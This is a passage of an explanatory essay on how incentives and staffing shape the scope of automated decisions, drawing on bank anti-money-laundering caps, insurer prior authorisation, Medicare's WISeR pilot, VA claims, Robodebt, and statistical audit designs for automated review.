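Harm can also go unmeasured because nobody has a reason to measure it. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and objectively and their workers respond strongly to incentives. Their explanation is that most jobs involve several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A worker who spends more time on one task has less for the others, so rewarding the measured tasks draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, the employer does best with a weak reward or none.

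Suppose a claims handler takes six minutes to close a claim and another six to search it properly for errors. On a fixed wage of A$60 an hour, the handler has no reason to prefer either task and does both as asked. The insurer can count closed claims but not missed errors, and it introduces a bonus of A$1 for each claim closed. The handler now skims for errors and closes twice as many claims. A proper search catches 80% of errors, and skimming catches 10%. The table shows the results for 80 claims, eight of which would each lead to a wrong payment of A$250 unless the error is caught.

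| For 80 claims | Fixed wage | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Handler hours | 16 | 8 |
| Wages and bonus | A$960 | A$560 |
| Wrong payments that get through | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Loss from wrong payments | A$400 | A$1,800 |
| Total cost to the insurer | A$1,360 | A$2,360 |

The insurer sees its cost per claim fall from A$12 to A$7 but is A$1,000 worse off. A larger bonus would not help. The insurer could measure the errors, or give the two tasks to different people so that whoever looks for errors has no bonus to lose.

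The argument assumes that handlers will search properly for a fixed wage. If handlers without a bonus did very little of either task, the insurer would face a harder choice. The conflict between the tasks disappears when doing one well helps with the other, as it might if careful handlers had fewer claims reopened.

A manager who decides the scope of automation faces the same choice on a larger scale, because raising the automation rate and keeping errors low compete for the same staff. A bonus for the automation rate discourages the manager from spending any staff time on audits. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the broader observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

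### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

In one well-documented case, managers had a measure of harm, and it repeatedly showed that they were reviewing too little. American banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. Software scans the transactions and raises alerts, and investigators decide which alerts justify a report. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* describes how U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the country, ran this process from 2004 to 2014. The bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed in 2018 that the statement was true.

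U.S. Bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace in April 2004. One part of it gave each transaction a monthly score for how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's advice, U.S. Bank had this part produce a fixed number of alerts, instead of one for every transaction above a certain score, as a risk-based system would have done. The bank lowered that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. The other part was a set of 22 rules, called Queries, that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity. The bank said it lowered the number of score-based alerts to concentrate on Queries, which were more likely to find something. That would have been sensible if the bank had not also capped the six Queries that produced the most alerts.

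Staff wrote as early as 2005 that the limits were "increasingly based on staffing levels" and that this was a risk for the bank. For much of the period, U.S. Bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. On December 1, 2009, the officer in charge of its anti-money-laundering work sent the chief compliance officer a memo that described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting. The officer projected that the bank would file 47% more suspicious activity reports in 2009 than in 2007 and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, while its staff had grown by 15.6%. The officer got no answer and sent a similar memo in April 2010. Several months later, the bank hired two investigators.

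The memo also reported on tests that the bank had been running since at least 2007. Investigators sampled items that fell just short of the cut-off and examined them as if they had raised an alert. These tests directly measured what the bank was missing because of the caps. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) adds an average for the 2011 tests and a later sample that an outside consultant examined.

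| Check | What investigators examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Up to October 2009 | 47 items just outside the cut-off | 17 needed a report (36%) |
| Year to November 2011 | Items just below the caps on four Queries | 30–80% needed a report, 50% on average |
| 2014, by the consultant | 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013, below the caps | 26 had no reasonable explanation (38%) |

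The 2009 memo gave the first result as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them, but the bank had nobody to investigate the extra alerts. The bank stopped the tests in about April 2012.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the bank stopped the tests mainly because they kept finding suspicious activity that it had no staff to deal with. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because he knew that the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, could ask to see them. He wrote instead that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument had acknowledged that it relied on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so.

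A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the limit on score-based alerts. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with fixed score thresholds that staff had chosen to reproduce the old limit. The thresholds looked like the risk-based method that regulators wanted, but the system still raised about 500 alerts a month. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014. In June 2013, a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some of them perhaps twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. These are counts of customers, so the number of alerts may have been different.

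### What the caps had hidden, and what they cost

The regulator discovered the practice in 2014, and U.S. Bank later re-examined transactions from several six-month periods. This produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million in transactions. FinCEN attributed 1,528 of the reports, covering about $318 million, to the caps. The rest came from poor checks on high-risk customers and from Western Union transfers that the bank had not monitored. Since each review covered only six months, the total for the whole period was probably much higher.

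About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a much smaller share than in the earlier tests. This is not surprising, because the tests sampled items just below the cut-off on a few Queries, where suspicious activity should be most common, while the later review went much further below it and covered other kinds of transaction. Several alerts can also lead to a single report. A manager in 2011 could therefore have correctly concluded that the cut-off was in the wrong place, but not that half of all the hidden alerts needed a report.

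Even at 9%, investigating the alerts looks worthwhile. Assuming each alert took $200 of staff time, the bank would have spent about $2,300 per report, and the average report covered transactions worth $339,000. But that figure is the amount of money moved, not the harm it did. A report records a suspicion, and neither the tests nor the later review established how many of the transactions were criminal or whom they harmed.

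Nearly all of that harm fell on people outside the bank, who appear nowhere in its accounts. The bank's own loss came in February 2018, more than eight years after the memo, when it agreed to pay $613 million. Paul, Weiss' *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018) explains how the regulators credited some penalties against others, which leaves these payments:

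| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Department of Justice (forfeiture) | $453 million |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | $75 million |
| FinCEN | $70 million |
| Federal Reserve | $15 million |

At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 200 more investigators would have cost about $100 million over the five years from 2009. The comparison with the penalties is inexact because they also covered the Western Union transfers and the bank's failure to report a customer who ran an illegal lending business. But U.S. Bank seems to have lost money on the caps even by its own accounts. The managers who kept the caps in place had saved on staff every year and could not know whether the bank would ever be penalised. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, the prosecutor Geoffrey Berman described the bank as running the programme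 "on the cheap". FinCEN also imposed a $450,000 penalty on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. Subordinates and regulators had warned him about the caps.

The U.S. Bank case has limits as evidence about AI. SearchSpace was an older system that relied heavily on fixed rules, and the caps reduced what people saw without giving the system new powers. The effect on automation scope was still much the same as if the bank had relaxed a risk threshold, because a transaction that raised no alert went through without anyone deciding about it. U.S. Bank is also unusual because its compliance chief concealed the caps, removing mentions of them from a presentation for the chief executive. Most organisations that lack a measure of harm have probably never had one. Court cases also come only from banks that got caught, so they cannot show how often staffing determines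 what a bank reviews. However, FinCEN had already told the industry that staff-based caps were reckless, which suggests that other banks used them too.

### TD Bank's flat budget

TD Bank, the tenth largest bank in the United States, had an explicit cost target. Senior executives enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to rise from one year to the next. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank's profits and risks grew considerably over the same period. The bank made no material changes to its monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022. Between January 2018 and April 2024, it left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside automatic monitoring. Three money laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. TD Bank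 pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay over $1.8 billion to settle the Justice Department's case.

According to court papers from the U.S. Department of Justice, the rule applied to all budgets, so executives had not singled out compliance. But a general limit on costs does the most damage where nobody measures the benefit of the spending. A branch manager could argue for more staff by pointing to lost sales, while the compliance department would have had to point to crime that the bank had failed to notice.

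FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) describes a case that closely fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument. In their annual self-assessments, the two TD Bank executives responsible for the anti-money-laundering programme listed keeping it within the flat budget as an "accomplishment", and said they had done so without compromising the bank's risk appetite, the amount of risk it was willing to accept. The saving was easy to verify, but the claim about risk was not, because most transactions were unmonitored. TD Bank admitted only the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account, so this detail is weaker evidence than the agreed facts about U.S. Bank.

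TD Bank did track its backlog of alerts. In 2018 more than 70,000 alerts were waiting, and reports to the board showed the investigation teams in "red". When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head of the programme proposed, among other things, looking for ways to make reviews less rigorous. By 2020, after the bank had hired more staff and paid for overtime, the backlog was back in "green". But the backlog could not reveal the main problem, the unmonitored 92% of transactions, because a transaction that the system does not scan cannot raise an alert.

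Unlike U.S. Bank, which sampled the activity below its caps and knew roughly what it was missing, TD Bank had a measure of delay that improved while most of its transactions went unexamined. Leaving them unexamined may also have increased the harm. Employees described the bank as "convenient" for criminals, and one of the networks gave staff more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep its deposits moving. People who want to break the law can choose the bank that checks least, an effect the simple cost model leaves out because it treats the chance of a bad case as fixed.

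Some of the evidence was available without any software. TD Bank produced a monthly report of the customers who handled the most cash. According to FinCEN, the 2020 reports included a New York-area company, supposedly in the clothing business, that put through between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. An analyst had highlighted the company. The compliance officer's only comment in that period was to ask for the report quarterly instead of monthly.

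## What do records from health insurance and public benefits show?

When a bank skips a review, a suspicious payment may go through. A health insurer or benefits agency can also do harm by refusing treatment or money, and the person refused usually has to find and prove the mistake. Software that approves claims therefore carries different risks from software that refuses them, although both shorten the queue.

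Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The doctor's office sends a request with medical records, and the insurer checks whether its rules cover the treatment for that patient. Insurers use it to avoid paying for unnecessary or fraudulent care. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* cites a poll in which 69% of insured adults called prior authorisation a burden.

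### Which requests a clinician sees

At many insurers, software now screens requests for care first, approves the straightforward ones, and sends the rest to a clinician. In July 2026 Wayne DeVeydt, UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that Cigna and Aetna take the same position.

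Stacie Sutter, an executive at Ensemble Health Partners, which handles billing for hospitals and doctors, told TechTarget that it is technically true but incomplete to say the software does not refuse anybody. The software selects which requests enter what she calls the "denial risk pathway".

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests. Its software approves some automatically and sends the rest to clinicians, who refuse one in five. If the software sends them 100 requests, they refuse 20. If engineers tighten the criteria for automatic approval so that the software sends 300, the clinicians refuse 60, provided the extra requests are about as doubtful as the first 100. The change in the software triples the number of refusals, even though clinicians still make every one. Whether patients are worse off depends on how many of the 40 extra refusals are correct.

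Sutter also says that physicians used to check random samples of automatically approved requests and now spend their time on the cases that the software flags. If so, they can no longer tell whether the unflagged requests were any better than the flagged ones. Sutter's employer works for the providers who send these requests, and hers is a single account, so it does not establish how common the change is. She wants insurers to publish separate approval, denial and overturn rates for the requests that software routes to clinicians and those it does not.

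She does not oppose automation, and describes a test by Ensemble and a national insurer in which radiology requests are processed without a person on either side. She reports a 92% success rate, with answers within an hour. Automatic approval is safer for patients than automatic refusal, because a mistaken approval costs the insurer money but the patient still gets treated. The insurer therefore has a financial reason to look for mistaken approvals, but much less reason to look for wrongful refusals, which harm people outside the company.

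### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Requiring a doctor to make every refusal offers little protection if the doctor does not read the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica article, describes a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna used it on bills for care that patients had already received, not on requests for prior authorisation. The software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list that Cigna accepted for the procedure. If it was not, a company doctor signed off the refusal in a batch with others.

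ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes per claim. A company that counted these signatures as human review would have reported that none of the refusals were automated.

Internal documents also show that in 2014 Cigna considered widening the system by adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the list. It expected to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. It noted a risk of "negative customer experience". In another document, Cigna estimated that about 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal.

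There is documentary evidence that Cigna weighed savings and expected appeals when it considered extending PxDx, but the claim that the savings led it to accept wrongful refusals is an inference. The low appeal rate does not help settle this, because people may not appeal a refusal if it is correct or if the bill is too small to be worth disputing.

Cigna replied that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that it could not deny anyone care because patients had already been treated. The last point is correct, but a patient billed for the treatment still loses money. Patients sued in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed.

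### What UnitedHealthcare and CVS counted

Medicare is the US public insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger people with disabilities. Many members choose Medicare Advantage, which private insurers provide. In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on care after a hospital stay, such as a place in a nursing or rehabilitation facility. The report is based on internal documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna.

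UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for such care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was introducing several kinds of automation. In early 2021, a company committee tentatively approved a model to help process authorisations. According to the minutes, tests of the model had led to faster handling and more refusals, and the extra refusals were due to evidence that the original reviewers had missed.

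The minutes may have been right. The refusal rate will rise if a model finds overlooked evidence, but also if it misreads records, and handling time doesn't distinguish between the two. To find out, the committee would have needed clinicians to review the additional refusals without knowing the model's answer. In late 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group also explored whether machine learning could predict which refusals patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. An insurer could use such predictions to correct likely mistakes before patients had to appeal, or to find refusals it could safely leave in place.

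CVS documents show that the company expected to save about $4 million a year from a project that used AI to cut spending on nursing facilities. Within months, it raised the forecast to more than $77 million over three years, so savings were a documented measure of the project's success. The documents do not establish that AI caused the industry's refusals, and UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate could have risen for other reasons, including changes in who managed the reviews.

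All three companies disputed the report. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterised its clinical practices and did not account for government criteria that require closer scrutiny of this kind of care. Humana called it partisan and misleading, and CVS said it misrepresented the company's use of prior authorisation.

Outsiders have been able to measure wrongful refusals. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general reported on a random sample of refusals by large Medicare Advantage insurers from one week of June 2019. It found that 13% of the refused prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Since 2024, federal rules have required these insurers to consider each patient's circumstances, so they cannot rely on an algorithm's general prediction alone. A California law in force since January 2025 requires that a licensed clinician make any decision to refuse care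 as medically unnecessary. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed contract claims to proceed against UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long a patient will need care. UnitedHealth says the tool guides staff and does not make coverage decisions.

### How WISeR pays for refusals

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorisation until 2026, when a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) introduced it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) describes it as one of the largest expansions of prior authorisation in the programme's history. Six technology companies, one in each state, review requests for 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid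 injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. A doctor can treat a patient without submitting a request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, pays these contractors a share of the spending that their refusals avert. It pays Medicare's ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, as the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, explains in GAO's *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, Centers for Medicare & Medicaid* (2026). Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a refused request earns

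25% × B × (1 − d) × m.

B is the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that area has the treatment. The discount d is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The discount keeps contractors from being paid for savings Medicare was already making. The multiplier m depends on the contractor's quality score. Contractors earn nothing for requests they approve.

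For a treatment with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 4%, the table shows how much a contractor earns per refusal and how many refusals it needs to earn $240,000.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment per refusal | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $240 | 1,000 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $228 | 1,053 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $216 | 1,112 |

A contractor with the worst score can therefore make up for its lower rate by issuing about 11% more refusals, as long as nobody overturns them. According to HFMA, the American Hospital Association complained of a "perverse incentive" before the pilot began, when the association expected contractors to receive only 10 to 20% of the savings.

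CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several protections. A contractor earns nothing from a refusal if it approves the request on resubmission, or if the doctor or patient wins an appeal. It can collect only once per patient and treatment, but must cover the cost of unlimited resubmissions. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a contractor for poor performance. Expulsion would cost a contractor far more than a 10% reduction, so the incentive depends heavily on how readily CMS would expel one. The protections that rely on resubmission and appeal do not help a patient who gives up after a refusal.

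The formula also changes the usual pressure to reduce review. Suppose a clinician's review costs the contractor $30 and a lasting refusal earns it $240. If the chance of a lasting refusal is below 12.5%, the contractor saves money by approving the request automatically. Above 12.5%, it gains by sending the request to a clinician, and gains more if the clinician is quick and inclined to refuse. This is the cost model's rule from the contractor's point of view, with a payment for refusal in place of a loss from error.

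### What the clinician has to decide

Officially, WISeR automates approvals but not refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes the agency's aim as "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Before a contractor refuses a request, a clinician must conduct a medical review and confirm that it does not meet Medicare's criteria. The contractor may also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing information, so a refusal does not always mean that the treatment was unnecessary.

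Patients and doctors find it hard to tell how much the clinician contributes. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful narrowing of the spine, was refused an injection three times. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, reports that he learned after the third refusal that AI had made the decision. That conflicts with CMS's rule unless a clinician had merely confirmed the AI's decision. James Webb, a radiologist in Oklahoma, told CBS News that the contractor refused a procedure because of numbness, even though he had documented four times that the patient had none. Jeremy Friese, who heads the Oklahoma contractor Humata Health, said he had not heard of the AI inventing information. Software or a hurried person could make an error like the one Webb describes, but a careful reading of the file should have caught it.

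The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that clinicians protect patients only if they have enough time to evaluate a request and the authority to overrule the AI, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Cigna's batches are a good reason to take the point about time seriously.

CMS also began exempting some doctors from review in July 2026. Doctors qualify if contractors approve at least 90% of their requests, with a minimum of ten requests. The guide lets contractors lower this threshold but not raise it. For at least a year, exempt doctors' claims need no prior authorisation or review before payment, and the contractor may ask for records on no more than ten claims a year. The ten-request minimum is a small sample, so a doctor whose requests met the rules only 75% of the time would still have about a 24%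 chance of getting at least nine out of ten approved. The exemption spares honest doctors much pointless paperwork, and contractors have no financial reason to be generous with it because they earn nothing from exempt doctors.

### WISeR's first months

EFF sued CMS for records about the pilot and obtained contracts, status reports and complaints. According to EFF, two of the contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more requests than it approved. One request went unanswered for 83 days, although the standard is three days.

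CMS had noticed problems early. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters it sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days. Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters on prior authorisation. CMS questioned Virtix about "denial patterns" and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer in Ohio, whose online portal had missed an extended deadline. Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its technical problems had not affected clinical review.

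Friese said that the system run by Humata, one of the contractors, gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data supports approval. This rate excludes requests where the software finds the data insufficient. If 70% of requests had sufficient data, the immediate approval rate for all requests would be about 62%. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, happens to cite the same figure for Texas, where officials estimated that doctors were getting 62% of requests approved at the first attempt, but a different company handles that state.

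The best evidence on the overall effect comes from Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University, who compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% and the other listed treatments by 19.5%, relative to the trend elsewhere (HealthDay, *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program*, 2026). Procedures that CMS had planned to include but never did showed no real drop, so the approval requirement probably caused the decline (Money Talks News, *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*). The decline in back injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, so some of the early decline was probably due to delay and confusion. The decline in the other treatments hardly changed, from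 21% to 18%.

Neprash said that the researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. CMS's payment formula does not distinguish between the two. It credits a lasting refusal with the average cost of the treatment and does not subtract later costs. Dorota Gribbin, a New Jersey physician, told CBS News that one patient went to the hospital for more expensive care before the approval arrived. Medicare also pays for the additional appeals. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals that Hanson cites, procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

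The government has substantial reasons to review these treatments. CBS News reports that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, which led the health department's inspector general to warn of fraud. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* puts the spending per person at $143 in Ohio and $674 in Oklahoma. Medical need alone seems unlikely to explain that gap. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. Abe Sutton, director of the CMS centre running the pilot, says it aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care. He accepts, however, that only a small percentage of providers commit waste, fraud or abuse.

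Documents show that the contractors earn money from refusals, but we can only infer that this made them refuse more. A rushed launch and incomplete paperwork could also have produced many refusals, and CMS chose these treatments because it expected to find misuse. A fairer test would give the same requests to two groups of contractors, one paid according to savings and the other according to cost.

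The records contain much clearer evidence about the effect of a deadline. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked full functionality and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The company wrote that because CMS would not postpone the start, "auto-affirming is the only path available". The launch date therefore led the company to plan to automate 100% of decisions in a programme meant to increase review. EFF's records also include complaints from Ohio doctors in March about waits of several weeks, so automatic approval, if it happened as planned, did not make the process fast.

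Congress has not settled whether the pilot will continue. GAO concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the pilot's founding notice to Congress before it took effect. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) describes this as a party-line vote. A Republican-majority House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on December 11, 2026, and Hanson points out that lawmakers could use the next spending bill to halt the pilot. A 2025 planning document that EFF obtained discusses adding more urgent services, such as cancer treatment and air ambulances.

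### Veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) compensates people for disabilities caused by their military service. It has about 600,000 pending claims, and 80% of them are waiting for evidence, according to FedScoop's *VA's AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Software could help with those roughly 480,000 claims by collecting and sorting records, without deciding anything. Robert Orifici, the department's acting deputy chief information officer, told a House subcommittee in 2026 that a trained employee decides every disability claim and that AI only supports the decision.

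Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that the department had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025, which made it harder to keep a person involved. She said the automated tools often produce incorrect information and the department punishes employees who miss production standards. If she is right, examiners can meet their targets by accepting the software's output but fall behind when they correct its mistakes, so the override rate would fall even if the software became no more accurate.

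The department's inspector general had reported in April that about 8,000 automated decisions or letters in a related programme, the pension and fiduciary service, left out findings in the veteran's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. These were not disability compensation claims, so they do not contradict Orifici's statement. An incomplete letter also does not prove that the decision was wrong. But veterans who do not know which points the department has already accepted will find it harder to judge whether to appeal, and appeals are one of the few ways to discover wrong decisions.

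The backlog is documented, and Orifici presented AI as a way to make faster decisions. No comparable evidence shows that the staff cuts or production standards led the department to let software decide claims. The more plausible danger is that employees still sign every decision but have less time for each. At the hearing, members of both parties wanted people to keep deciding claims. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, was optimistic about some of the department's other uses of AI, such as detecting fraudulent changes to bank details, but warned that deploying AI without enough attention to governance had already had unintended consequences.

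### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government removed the human check from decisions against people. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an independent public inquiry, published its report in July 2023.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office holds figures for the whole year. Officials had long compared the income people reported with the tax office's figures to find those who might have under-reported. A discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Staff would contact the person and, if necessary, get payslips from employers.

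Under Robodebt, which began as a pilot in 2015, the government stopped routinely collecting that evidence. It asked recipients to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt. For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income while on benefits. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages to A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having failed to report A$1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment.

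The need for staff to do the reviews had limited the number of cases. Staff had carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, but by late 2016 the automated system was starting as many as 20,000 a week. The same number of staff could give each case only about a fiftieth as much attention as before, so the scheme could not have run at that volume with the old checks.

The influence of a savings target is well documented here. The 2015 federal budget included a package of welfare compliance measures, centred on Robodebt, that the government expected would save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission traced how officials developed the proposal for ministers who wanted savings. In 2014 the social services department had received internal legal advice that income averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left out this advice. Because the savings depended on the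 debts the system raised, false debts added to the forecast savings as much as real ones did. It is harder to establish what each official understood, and the Commission made separate findings about individuals.

The government received evidence of the errors. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge these rulings in court, where a judgment would have bound it in other cases. It kept using averaging, so a person could win an appeal without changing how the department treated others.

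In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, the judge found that the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission uncovered further evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

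## Which measures can hold automation scope to a safe limit, and what do they cost?

The Australian government kept averaging incomes after tribunal members had ruled against it, and U.S. Bank ended the tests that showed what its caps missed. Both had evidence of harm, but no rule required them to act on it. To hold automation scope to a safe limit, an organisation has to measure errors and decide in advance what happens to the scope when the results are bad, out of date or missing.

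### Auditing the low-risk band

Suppose the company in the four-band example audits a random sample from its low band because it wants to be confident that the band's error rate is below the break-even point of about 0.156%. The true rate, unknown to the company, is 0.05%.

By the rule of three, that takes about 1,920 cases without an error. At $5 each, they cost $9,600, far less than the $85,000 a month that the company gains by automating the band. But a sample of this size from the low band would contain no errors only 38% of the time, so the company would usually fail a system that should pass.

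A larger sample that permits a few errors is fairer. In each row of the table, a system exactly at the break-even point would pass only 5% of the time.

| Errors permitted | Cases to audit | Cost | Chance that the low band passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,920 | $9,600 | 38% |
| 1 | 3,040 | $15,200 | 55% |
| 2 | 4,030 | $20,150 | 67% |
| 4 | 5,860 | $29,300 | 83% |

The largest of these audits costs $19,700 more than the smallest, but it raises the chance of a correct approval by about 44 percentage points, which is worth roughly $38,000 in the first month alone. The smallest audit is good enough for the very low band, where one case in 10,000 is wrong, because that band would pass it 83% of the time.

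Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80% of them, as the company's reviewers do, a system at the break-even point will appear wrong in only 0.125% of cases. The clean sample must then grow to 2,400 cases, and the audit that permits four errors must grow to about 7,320.

The company can make this correction only if it knows how many errors its auditors miss. Suppose it assumes that they catch every error, but they skim the files and catch only 10%. The medium band, with an error rate of 0.5%, would then pass the smallest audit 38% of the time, as often as the low band does when the auditors are careful. A careful audit of the medium band would almost always find at least one error. The company could measure how many errors its auditors miss by planting cases with known errors among the ones they check. It should also hide the system's decision from them until they have made their own.

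Collecting this evidence before automation adds almost no cost, because people still review every case. In one month, reviewers would catch about 10 errors in the low band, compared with about 31 if the band were at the break-even point. One month of records would therefore be enough to tell the difference, as long as the software stores what it would have decided and the reviewers are really checking.

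### Limits that narrow the scope

An error rate that was acceptable in January may be too high by June, because customers, fraudsters and the software all change. The company could therefore keep auditing 1,920 low-band cases a month. If auditors found three or more errors in a month, the band would go back to human review until someone found the cause.

If the true rate stayed at 0.05%, this limit would trip by chance in about 7% of months, or roughly once a year. It would trip in 58% of months if the rate rose to the break-even point, and almost certainly in the first month if the rate rose tenfold. Monthly audits of this size are therefore good at catching a serious failure but slow to catch a small decline.

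An error limit is weakest after the alarm goes off, because returning the low band to review takes about 2,100 hours of work a month. If the company has let those reviewers go, a manager who sees the alarm will be tempted to raise the limit instead. An error limit therefore requires some spare staff, or customers who will put up with a slower queue for a while. The company could reduce this need by returning only the riskiest part of the band.

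An error limit also does nothing if the audits stop, because then nobody finds any errors. A permission that expires prevents this. For example, the system may handle the low band for three months, after which the band returns to human review unless somebody presents a new audit. If U.S. Bank's caps had depended on recent test results, they would have lapsed once the tests ended.

### How quickly evidence goes stale

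*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* combines an error limit with expiring evidence and tests the combination on past transactions. A model gives every transaction a fraud score. The system can approve low scores and block high ones, and analysts review the rest. Analysts also audit a random share of the automated transactions, but the results arrive only after a delay. The system may approve everything below a given score if

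u + D × a ≤ the error limit.

Here u is the highest plausible error rate given the audit results, a is the average age of the audited cases in days, and D is how much the error rate might have risen per day since then. As the audited cases age, a grows, and the permission eventually lapses without anyone having to withdraw it.

On one day in a set of online payments, the procedure used 6,643 audited transactions, which contained 85 errors and were about 15 days old on average. This gave a u of 1.906%, just under the 2% limit. With D set to zero, the system approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 transactions. Analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. The error rate among the approved transactions turned out to be 1.48%. If the company had allowed for the error rate to rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, u plus this allowance would have been about 2.06%, and this score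 threshold would have failed.

The study then varied the share of automated payments that analysts audit, with results arriving three days late. It reports the total share of payments that a person had to look at. The two middle columns follow from that total and the audit rate.

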